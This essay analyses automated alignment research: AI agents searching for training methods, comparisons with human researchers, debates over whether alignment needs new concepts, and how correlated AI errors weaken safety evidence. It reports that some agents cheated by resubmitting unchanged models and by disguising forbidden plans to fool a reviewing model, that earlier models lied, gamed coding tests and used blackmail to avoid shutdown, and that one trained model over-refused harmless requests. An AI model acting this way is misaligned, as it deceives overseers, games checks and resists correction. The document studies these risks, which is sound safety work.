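The agents were very conservative. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Anthropic says the agents mostly converged on methods that the research literature favoured.

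The agents could still change methods. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers, and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better. Preference optimisation was just as well known, but the agents did respond to evidence, unlike the Dublin agent that kept writing that it should pivot but didn't.

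The agents created the winning sycophancy method by combining and tuning two established techniques, steering and learning from a copy. The method first steers the internal activity of a copy of the model away from sycophantic answers, then trains the original model to match the steered copy.

Chen and colleagues tested which parts mattered by rerunning the sycophancy search with fewer techniques allowed.

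| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

Limiting the agents to one familiar technique lost most of the gain, and letting them build better data didn't make up for it. Adding a second familiar technique recovered most of the loss. Each row is a single run on one small model, so the exact figures could easily change. But in this case, the agents needed a wide choice of existing methods more than an invention. No such experiment can show whether an unknown method would have done even better.

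Chen and colleagues also found that how widely agents explored did not track how well they did. They sorted the proposals into families of methods and measured variety with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of recent proposals in family *i*. A set of proposals with entropy *H* is as varied as one spread evenly over 2^*H* families. If eight families are in equal use, the entropy is 3 bits. If 92% of proposals belong to one family and 8% to another, it is about 0.4 bits.

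Averaged over the ten failures, variety stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly while the best score kept rising. This is limited evidence against variety, because the best score so far can never fall and will rise during a run whether or not variety helps. Runs also reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when exploration was widest. Agents may need variety to find a good approach and much less of it to refine one.

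### Against 30 human ideas

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Every researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants to help search the literature and write up their ideas, but had to come up with the ideas themselves.

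The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the results on every safety test and passed the ability check, so beating the human score was easy. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

On deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs. This comparison favors the agents, because their average covers only the best methods from long searches, while the researchers' average covers individual ideas. When Anthropic compared the best result from each side, the agents were ahead by 20%.

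Even that comparison is uneven, because the human researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. Each of the agents' headline results is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods had measured scores that varied with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would be about eight points too high on average. The human ideas did not have this advantage, since there were only about four per failure and the team trained each one three times.

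A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 recorded attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. So this kind of automated alignment research depends on readable reasoning, one of the main things that a familiar design helps to preserve.

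The human ideas were often conventional too. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied mainly on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The agent used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in them was true, while the human focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure.

The scoring rule may have made people more cautious. The deception proposal avoided preference optimisation partly because it can shift a model's behaviour in the wrong direction, and under a geometric mean a single bad result would have reduced the whole score to zero. Someone with one attempt has good reason to choose a method that will probably work. The agents mostly avoided risky methods too, even though an agent with 150 attempts can risk failing on some of them.

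Chen and colleagues then gave the human ideas to the agents. In 30 new runs, the agents had to implement one human idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. Both groups started from a survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless to agents. In a separate test, agents with no internet access scored 29.4% on sycophancy with such a survey and 20.7% without it, though these were single runs.

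A further test on jailbreaks gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. Different starting points had helped a great deal in the April study, but here they added variety only briefly. These teams began with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every kind of team was at about 0.4 bits. All the agents could see the same leaderboard, and they moved towards whatever was winning.

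The two results are therefore compatible. In April, the starting directions kept the agents working on different approaches for longer, and the team did better. In August, the agents converged so quickly that the experiment could hardly show what lasting variety would have achieved. To find out, a laboratory would have to keep some agents on separate approaches even while those approaches are producing worse results.

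### A filter for novelty

Chen and colleagues also reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking with a novelty requirement. An agent could train a model only if an AI judge scored its idea above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge could search the web for earlier work, and it based the score on how predictable the idea would have been to a researcher who knew the literature. Agents whose ideas fell short could try again any number of times.

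| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Better than without | About the same |
| Petri audit with filter | Worse than without | Much safer than without |

Without the filter, the agents' best methods were about as novel as the human ideas. With the filter, they were clearly more novel by this measure and did no worse on the benchmarks. Changing the agents' instructions could therefore reduce some of their conservatism, at least on these two problems.

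Some of the rise in novelty was inevitable, though, because the filter rejected everything its judge rated unsurprising, and agents with unlimited attempts will eventually produce something that passes. Three Claude models, including the one that had done the filtering, gave the final novelty scores, and all three could make the same mistakes about which ideas are new.

The audits were less encouraging than the benchmarks. On sycophancy, the novel method won on the benchmarks but was barely safer than the untrained model in open-ended conversations. On power seeking, it only matched the ordinary method's benchmark score but did far better in the audit. Chance may explain some of these discrepancies, since there was only one filtered run per failure, but a laboratory that chose between novel methods by benchmark score alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

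The methods' novelty was also limited. On the judges' scale, 61 to 80 points means a combination that most researchers wouldn't think to try, or a new component made from known ingredients, while a new mechanism needs at least 81. Both still fine-tuned an existing language model, so neither came close to leaving the current paradigm.

### Training a stronger model

Automated alignment researchers would be most useful if they could align systems more capable than themselves. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but had missed most of Anthropic's usual process. The unfinished model was only slightly more capable than its trainer, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's capability index compared with Sonnet 5's 156.

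Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together without making any one of them significantly worse. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set, about 2,400 examples that it built from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

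Coming within seven points with so little data is impressive, and Anthropic describes the method as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve its result on Petri, the audit that the main study used as an independent test. Production training also has to deal with many problems outside these ten. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

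A related experiment on two larger open models shows how a high score can be misleading. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, again trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. On the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 attempts that the team's checks rejected, 69 had this fault. The team caught it only because they had decided beforehand to measure unnecessary refusals.

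Long searches may also improve safety less than they improve scores. For prompt injection, the untrained model's audit rating was 8.7 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. For deception, a middling method reduced the rating from 7.5 to 5.4, and the winner did no better, at 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only these two failures and can't tell whether the benefits level off or grow more slowly. If they level off, hundreds of further variations on a good method would add little, and progress would have to come from better tests or a different kind of method.

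All these results depend on having a test score to improve. The agents had no such score for failures too new or rare to have a benchmark, or for alignment questions that people can only settle by argument. Even a measurable failure may be too slow to study this way. The agents could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after an AI system had been working for three days, five agents each testing one method at a time would need 90 days to test 150.

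## Which parts of alignment may need new ideas

All ten failures in Anthropic's August study had tests, and familiar methods reduced every one of them. The worry about conservative researchers concerns the parts of alignment that aren't like this. As a bottleneck argument, it has three premises:

1. Some alignment problems have no adequate method.
2. Finding one takes a new concept, because variations on existing methods won't be enough.
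3. Conservative automated researchers won't find that concept in time.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Suppose someone gives the first a 90% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. The conclusion then has a chance of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even so, a 23% chance that alignment research stalls would be well worth planning for.

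### What the optimists leave unsolved

Even people who think alignment is going well accept that parts of it still lack an adequate method. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), despite the essay's title. Earlier in 2025, Leike had been nervous about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. They cheated on coding tests, lied, and in some tests used blackmail to avoid being shut down. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much better on alignment in automated audits than the models Anthropic had released in May.

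Simple fixes were very effective against failures such as agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent turns against the people it works for. Anthropic made some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, and the failure rate fell to nearly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the improvement could come from models recognising that they are being tested. But when the team removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better.

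Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, Leike expects alignment work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust, and considers that problem unsolved. The team's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress on them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal Anthropic document, is also positive about most current models but argues that alignment is still unsolved. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

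Since Leike wrote in January, AI systems have proved major conjectures, so people can no longer count on understanding everything models do. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, but most alignment questions have no such check.

Researchers therefore do lack a method for aligning systems much more capable than people. But more work with known methods may be enough to solve the problem, so the claim that it requires a new concept needs separate support.

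### Inventive work and uncheckable work

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. "Number-go-up" research has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts internet text. This category includes some alignment research, such as work to reduce sycophancy or reward hacking.

What Carlsmith calls normal science also involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. (Kuhn used the term for work within a paradigm, but Carlsmith uses it to describe how people evaluate the work.) New experiments and formal proofs help settle these questions, and people have a good record of agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category.

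Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by argument. In alignment, it includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also includes philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

None of this depends on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because it made predictions that people could test. A safety case can be conceptual research even if it contains no new idea at all. The two properties give four combinations:

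| | Experiment or proof can check it | People can only argue about it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation on known ideas | A better mix of training data for reducing sycophancy | A safety case in the same form as the last model's |
| New concept | Relativity | AI debate, when researchers first proposed it |

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a less capable judge can decide it. Researchers proposed this in 2018, when they could do little to test it with existing models. Carlsmith points out that debate would have counted as empirical research if they had proposed it after experiments became possible. Better models can therefore let researchers test questions that were previously only conceptual.

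Conservative researchers will be short of new concepts, including ones that would be easy to check. Carlsmith has a separate worry about work that people can only argue about, even when it isn't new. The bottleneck argument is most convincing for problems that need new concepts and whose solutions people can only argue about.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) instead divides alignment by kind of work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making particular systems behave better, for example by auditing their training data. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering.

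Researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments, but in this division Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, because agents could easily automate the rest of empirical research without it. Agents that can run alignment experiments should arrive anyway, since the work takes almost the same skills as capability research. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people should work on what those agents will need, such as better metrics.

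Direct work might succeed without new concepts. Cotton-Barratt describes a system that already cares about being aligned and reflects on its own training updates, and thinks Claude 3 Opus may have done something like this by accident. But developers would struggle to be confident in the result, and the same doubt would return with every new generation of systems. They may therefore need a new concept to know that a system is aligned, even if they can align it without one.

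### Three candidates

The problem most likely to need a new concept is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check. Suppose an AI system guards a vault that people watch through cameras. Developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault using the system's internal activity. One possible reporter gives the true answer, while another gives the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. As long as the cameras work, both answer every training question correctly.

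The developers could add cases in which they know someone has tampered with a camera. That would catch the second reporter, but not one that gives whatever answer a careful investigator would believe. This reporter differs from an honest one only when the tampering fools everybody. Nobody can label those cases for training, so more data of the same kind doesn't help.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as the main example in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). Extreme sensor tampering makes a problem undetectable, which removes the training signal and makes trial and error useless. Wentworth thinks work on the core of ELK begins when a researcher asks how to manage without any accurate sensors. He says most people who get that far see no way to start and go back to an easier version of ELK.

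Nobody has found a method yet, but finding one may not require a new concept. Developers can inspect every number inside a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and Carlsmith thinks that a huge amount of interpretability research could plausibly help quite a lot. Researchers can also test ELK methods on small systems where they did the tampering themselves and know the truth. But they can decide only by argument whether success there would carry over to tampering that nobody can detect.

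Overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers seems less in need of new ideas. Besides debate, researchers can split a hard judgement into smaller ones, or train an AI model to imitate an expensive evaluation process so that they can use it more often. They don't know how capable a system these methods could oversee. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. Physicists might have the same trouble evaluating string theory produced by a superhuman AI.

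Experiments can explore some of that, as the April study did with a weak teacher and a strong student. Leike's best guess is that results on fuzzy tasks were poor because reasoning doesn't improve performance on the tasks the team has labels for. If so, better tasks and labels might help more than a new theory of oversight.

The choice of what to measure is harder to classify. Suppose one training method scores 90 on the best available alignment test, partly because it teaches the model to recognise tests, but would score 60 on a perfect test. A second method scores 80 on the available test and would score 75 on the perfect one. Agents that search for the highest score will choose the first method. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers could be better at designing training that works than at measuring whether it has worked, in which case optimising the best metrics could make alignment worse.

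Hidden tests can expose some bad metrics, as they did in the August study. But a metric for a future system must predict behaviour in situations that don't exist yet, so people have to judge it partly by argument. A familiar metric may be adequate, or the right one may depend on a concept that nobody has yet. The choice affects all the automated work that follows, because agents will improve their scores on whichever metric they are given.

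### A dispute about neurotransmitters

Wentworth also objected to Carlsmith's categories in his comments on the essay (collected on LessWrong in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*). He had been trying to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Wentworth believes the shorter figure measures how fast the chemical clears from the gap between cells. The researchers who reported it assumed that reabsorption does the clearing, but he thinks most of the chemical drifts away.

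A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements but would get the same two numbers. Wentworth expects this researcher to conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. To get further, someone has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what the experimenters think it is. He argues that ordinary science depends on such conceptual steps, so training an AI system mainly on experimental feedback won't reliably make it a good scientist.

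Carlsmith agreed that science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but his category is about how people can check a claim. If an AI system suggested that the shorter figure measures something other than reabsorption, biologists could design an experiment to check.

Wentworth replied that people can check only some of the feedback from such a system. If it points to a missing idea in a paper, a person can usually see whether the idea is missing, but if it finds nothing wrong, nobody can confirm that the paper is complete. Wentworth says he already has this problem with language models, whose feedback on a theory is sometimes positive even when the theory contains a basic confusion.

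A laboratory could partly test whether a system notices missing ideas by removing a key step from each of 100 good papers and counting how many gaps the system finds. If it finds 90, its success rate is 90% for the kinds of gap that people know how to create. The rate could be much lower for ideas that nobody has had yet, which are the kind alignment may need.

Ryan Greenblatt suggested using a lot of reinforcement learning to train the system to raise useful considerations, or accepting a system that isn't much worse at this than human researchers. Wentworth answered that heavy reinforcement learning teaches systems to game the reward, and he expected this to get worse as they became more capable. Later evidence is mixed. Leike reports that laboratories have so far reduced misbehaviour while scaling up reinforcement learning, but the agents in both of Anthropic's 2026 studies still tried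 to cheat.

Carlsmith's main reply was that capability research has the same difficulty. He thought asking an AI system for alignment ideas that people can verify is much like asking it for a new architecture and then verifying that it trains more efficiently. He wanted to know what would make alignment harder, and didn't think general pessimism about reinforcement learning answered this.

If AI systems miss ideas equally often in alignment and capabilities research, capabilities will also advance more slowly, and people will have more time. But a laboratory that misses a flaw in its alignment argument may deploy a dangerous system that looks safe, whereas it can still measure how good its current architecture is even if it has missed a better one. Carlsmith concedes in his essay that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that efforts to automate science in general might produce better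 ways of evaluating research only after AI progress has become very fast.

Wentworth roughly accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that if current training can't make AI systems good at conceptual work, developers will need different methods, and the resulting systems will probably not look much like language models. Carlsmith called this a fair point. It also counts against the view that conservatism is safer, because the systems best able to supply new alignment ideas would then be unfamiliar, and experience with today's models would be less useful for overseeing them.

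### Too few ideas, or too little judgement

A field may have too few new ideas, or it may have plenty and be unable to tell which are good. The remedies are different. Suppose a share *p* of all proposals is good, and reviewers accept a share *t* of the good ones and a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good is

*p* · *t* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

If one proposal in 1,000 is good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, only 1.8% of accepted proposals are good. Ten times as many proposals would bring ten times as many good ones, but the share would stay at 1.8%. If reviewers accepted only 0.5% of the bad ones, the share would rise to 15%.

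A low share of good ideas among accepted proposals is tolerable if experiments can identify the good ones. If about one accepted proposal in 56 is good, a laboratory that tests one a day would find a good idea about every eight weeks. If people can only argue about the proposals, they may not recognize the good one among the other 55. Asking agents for bolder proposals could then make good ideas even harder to find, since bold ideas are probably wrong more often.

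Most of the arguments for a bottleneck concern the difficulty of judging research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a talk at Anthropic from April 2025, Carlsmith focuses on whether people can tell that alignment research is good enough. He already finds AI systems decent at philosophy and useful for thinking through conceptual questions, and he doesn't argue that they will run out of ideas. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research to be hard to automate mainly because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Steven Byrnes, commenting under Carlsmith's essay, would drop the three categories and talk only about whether progress is easy or hard to verify.

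Wentworth's comments involve both a shortage of ideas, because an AI system may overlook a crucial concept, and a shortage of judgement, because people may be unable to tell that it has. His 2024 essay makes the strongest case for a shortage of ideas. He thinks that few people can make progress on the core problems, that doing so takes roughly the technical ability of a physicist with a doctorate, and that the field has mostly recruited people who can't.

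But his explanation of how the field went wrong also depends on poor judgement. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, spend a few months on research. Alice works on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After many such cases, most of the field is working on problems that give visible results, whether or not those problems matter most. He assumes this has happened and doesn't try to convince people who disagree, so the essay is better evidence of how the drift could happen than of how far it has gone.

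Human researchers are therefore less good at finding new ideas than the bottleneck argument assumes. Funding that follows visible results favours familiar work, much as a rule that keeps only higher scores does. Whether conservative agents would find a concept in time matters only compared with how soon people would find it, with or without the agents' help. Agents that do most of the routine work could also leave people more time for the hard problems, if people chose to use it that way.

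The evidence for conservatism and the arguments for a bottleneck are mostly about different things. Tang and Yang measured how widely agents' ideas range. Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt are mainly concerned that people will struggle to evaluate conceptual work, which would be just as hard if the agents were very original. But difficulty evaluating ideas can lead to conservatism, because a laboratory that can't tell good new ideas from bad ones has a sensible reason to stay with methods it knows, even if its agents propose better ones.

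### How far known methods might go

Leike's optimism depends on a plan that puts off the hardest part, aligning a superintelligence. Under this plan, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that model can then work on the rest. They should be able to understand what the model is doing, because it would be working at their level and in their own field.

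Leike thinks laboratories can already measure progress in many of the necessary areas. They have the April study's score for scalable oversight, automated audits for the behaviour of production models, and automated attacks for testing methods of controlling untrusted models. In other areas, researchers could write a list of criteria, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it was hard to cheat. Leike also reports that Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards have passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to researchers.

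Leike suggests that if agents have poor research taste, we could train them on examples of good taste, or let them try many things, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting ones. Trying many things could make up for a shortage of ideas, but the filtering takes judgement. Repetition also has limits, since in Wentworth's example both measurements would hold up however often people repeated them. Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. The time they take is a poor measure of their importance, because a decision made in an afternoon can determine the next six months of work.

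A commenter under Leike's essay argues that this kind of judgement is also hard to isolate. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and people can't practically check every choice. Many won't matter, but people may not know in advance which ones will.

Carlsmith calls the first trustworthy AI that can do research at the level of top human experts an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product" and an earlier essay by Leike. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would also qualify. So if people could have solved the whole problem without AI help, they can also solve it by building an alignment MVP first, and probably faster.

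He is cautiously optimistic that this first step needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. It would mainly take a very large amount of the empirical work researchers already do, which is the kind of work conservative agents do best. Their experiments on scalable oversight, interpretability and how models generalise could also help people evaluate conceptual research later. Cotton-Barratt favours a similar order, in which empirical and direct work keep AI systems safe long enough to automate conceptual research.

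A familiar design would help here too. Carlsmith thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly working against people to gain power. If the first human-level AI researchers arrive soon, developers will probably build them with similar architectures and training, so they may not be schemers either. That argument would be weaker if developers switched to a different paradigm before then.

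A common objection is that superintelligence involves such extreme forces that its builders need to understand it as thoroughly as rocket engineers understand rockets. Carlsmith accepts the need for deep understanding but asks how much of rocketry or nuclear engineering came from ideas that neither experiment nor proof could check. The comparison supports his view of where understanding comes from, but it is less reassuring about safety, because engineers learned a lot from rockets that exploded and people may not get a second try with a superintelligence. They would have to learn from weaker systems and then judge, partly by argument, whether the lessons still apply.

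Greenblatt's estimate also suggests that alignment doesn't depend entirely on one missing concept. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%, and that the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. This is one researcher's judgement, but if he is right, doing more of the ordinary work would make a large difference.

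Carlsmith expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to need conceptual work that experiments can't check, and he doesn't rule out needing some of it for the first step, building a trustworthy AI researcher. His hope depends partly on that step not needing much of it, because otherwise people would need AI help with the same work they were building the researcher to do.

The plan also depends on what counts as a human-level alignment researcher. Carlsmith means one that performs every cognitive task in alignment research as well as top human experts, including finding new concepts. Leike would accept a researcher with weak taste if there were ways to compensate for it. An agent that runs excellent experiments but seldom departs from the literature might therefore be good enough for Leike's plan but fall short of Carlsmith's standard. A laboratory could easily mistake such an agent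 for one that meets Carlsmith's standard, because both would do well on every scored problem.

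## How shared assumptions weaken safety evidence

Conservative researchers could give a laboratory false confidence even if alignment needs no new concept. Researchers who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of their results pointing to safety may be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent results.

The fullest version of this argument is the AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that the agents aren't sabotaging the research. It also sets aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the laboratory would then know it had failed. Its concern is research that looks convincing but is wrong.

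### From one agent to the next

In their model, a laboratory has many copies of its current system, agent N, work with human researchers on the next one, agent N+1. They then make an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that agent N+1 isn't scheming to gain power or pursue some other hidden aim. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys agent N+1, which then helps to assess agent N+2. People hand over more of the research each time. If an assessment is wrong, the laboratory may therefore release a misaligned system and put it to work on the next assessment.

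Researchers can test agent N+1 only with stand-ins for real danger, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what each result implies about agent N+1 and combine the results.

An honesty test might really measure whether the model recognises tests, which would make the result misleading. But even if every result is sound and its uncertainty is correctly stated, a safety assessment could still be badly wrong if the assessor treats the results as independent when they are not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest agent N+1 is safe, but that all depend on the same theory of why language models behave as they do.

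Suppose, for example, that the assessor starts with a 20% chance that agent N+1 is scheming. A safe agent would pass the tests in all ten papers, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so if agent N+1 passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes

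0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that agent N+1 is scheming is now about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the first estimate. Any number of further papers based on the theory would lower it only to 2.4%. Research that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.3%. Conservative agents seem more likely to write an eleventh paper based on the theory than to question it.

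Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers reuse methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique, but others can appear suddenly. If agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

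Science often recovers from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But alignment researchers might discover a shared error only after deploying a dangerous system.

One objection is that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and trust it less. An assessor who discounted the ten papers correctly would arrive at 2.5%, and the laboratory would have wasted a lot of research without deceiving itself. But to choose the right discount, the assessor has to know roughly how much the papers have in common.

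### A hundred results worth three

The same problem appears when researchers average many measurements. Suppose *n* results estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ]

The first term shrinks as results accumulate, but the second stays at ρ however many there are. An average of *m* independent results has variance σ²/*m*, so the correlated results are worth as much as

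*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation | Worth of 10 results | Worth of 100 results | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |

These correlations are only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for alignment research, and real safety evidence isn't a simple average. But the table shows why a large volume of research can be misleading. At a correlation of 0.3, a laboratory that went from 100 results to a million would gain the equivalent of less than a tenth of one independent result.

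### How similar AI mistakes are

People have measured these correlations on simpler tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families do tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. By a rough estimate, human annotators were about twice as independent.

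Some of the questions were ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable minority view. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes amounted to only about 2.7 effective votes. Adding more models doesn't seem to help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of task and still got only about two effective votes by this measure.

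The overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since good models would agree with one another whenever the key was wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. An agent reviewing a similar agent's safety research might also be too generous.

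All these experiments tested models older than today's best on short questions with known answers. A research project involves many more decisions, which could make agents' errors either more varied or harder to notice.

### The cost of unfamiliar research

If a laboratory asks for less conventional research, people will find the results harder to check. A reviewer who has read fifty papers on honesty tests knows how such tests usually fail, but has no such experience with a method that an agent invented last week.

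Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to miss errors in research done by AI agents. Agents can make "alien" mistakes, which a human researcher wouldn't make and a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. That mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but models can also pick up clues too subtle for people to see. Later agents may support their conclusions with concepts no human can follow, and people would then be unable to find the errors.

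Training can make this worse. If developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch but keep making the ones reviewers miss. This could also happen with familiar methods, but reviewers probably catch more of the mistakes in those.

The variance formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose novel methods reduce the correlation between errors from 0.3 to 0.05, but each novel result has three times the error variance because it is harder to check. The average of the novel results is then more accurate than the average of the same number of familiar ones only if there are at least 15 of each.

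This calculation overstates the value of novelty in one respect, because it assumes that errors are as likely to make a system look dangerous as safe. If the errors that reviewers miss mostly make systems look safe, averaging more results won't remove the bias. This makes arguments that nobody can follow especially risky.

Research can be varied without being novel. A laboratory could test a system's behaviour, examine its internal activity and audit its training data, using methods that people already understand. These methods have different weaknesses, so one wrong assumption is less likely to undermine them all. A conservative agent could apply each method well, but it might not choose this mix on its own. In Anthropic's August study, agents that started from different ideas soon converged on whichever idea was doing best.

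### Making errors less alike

Using different model families helps somewhat. The best evidence comes from programming, where engineers have long tried to make software safer by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%.

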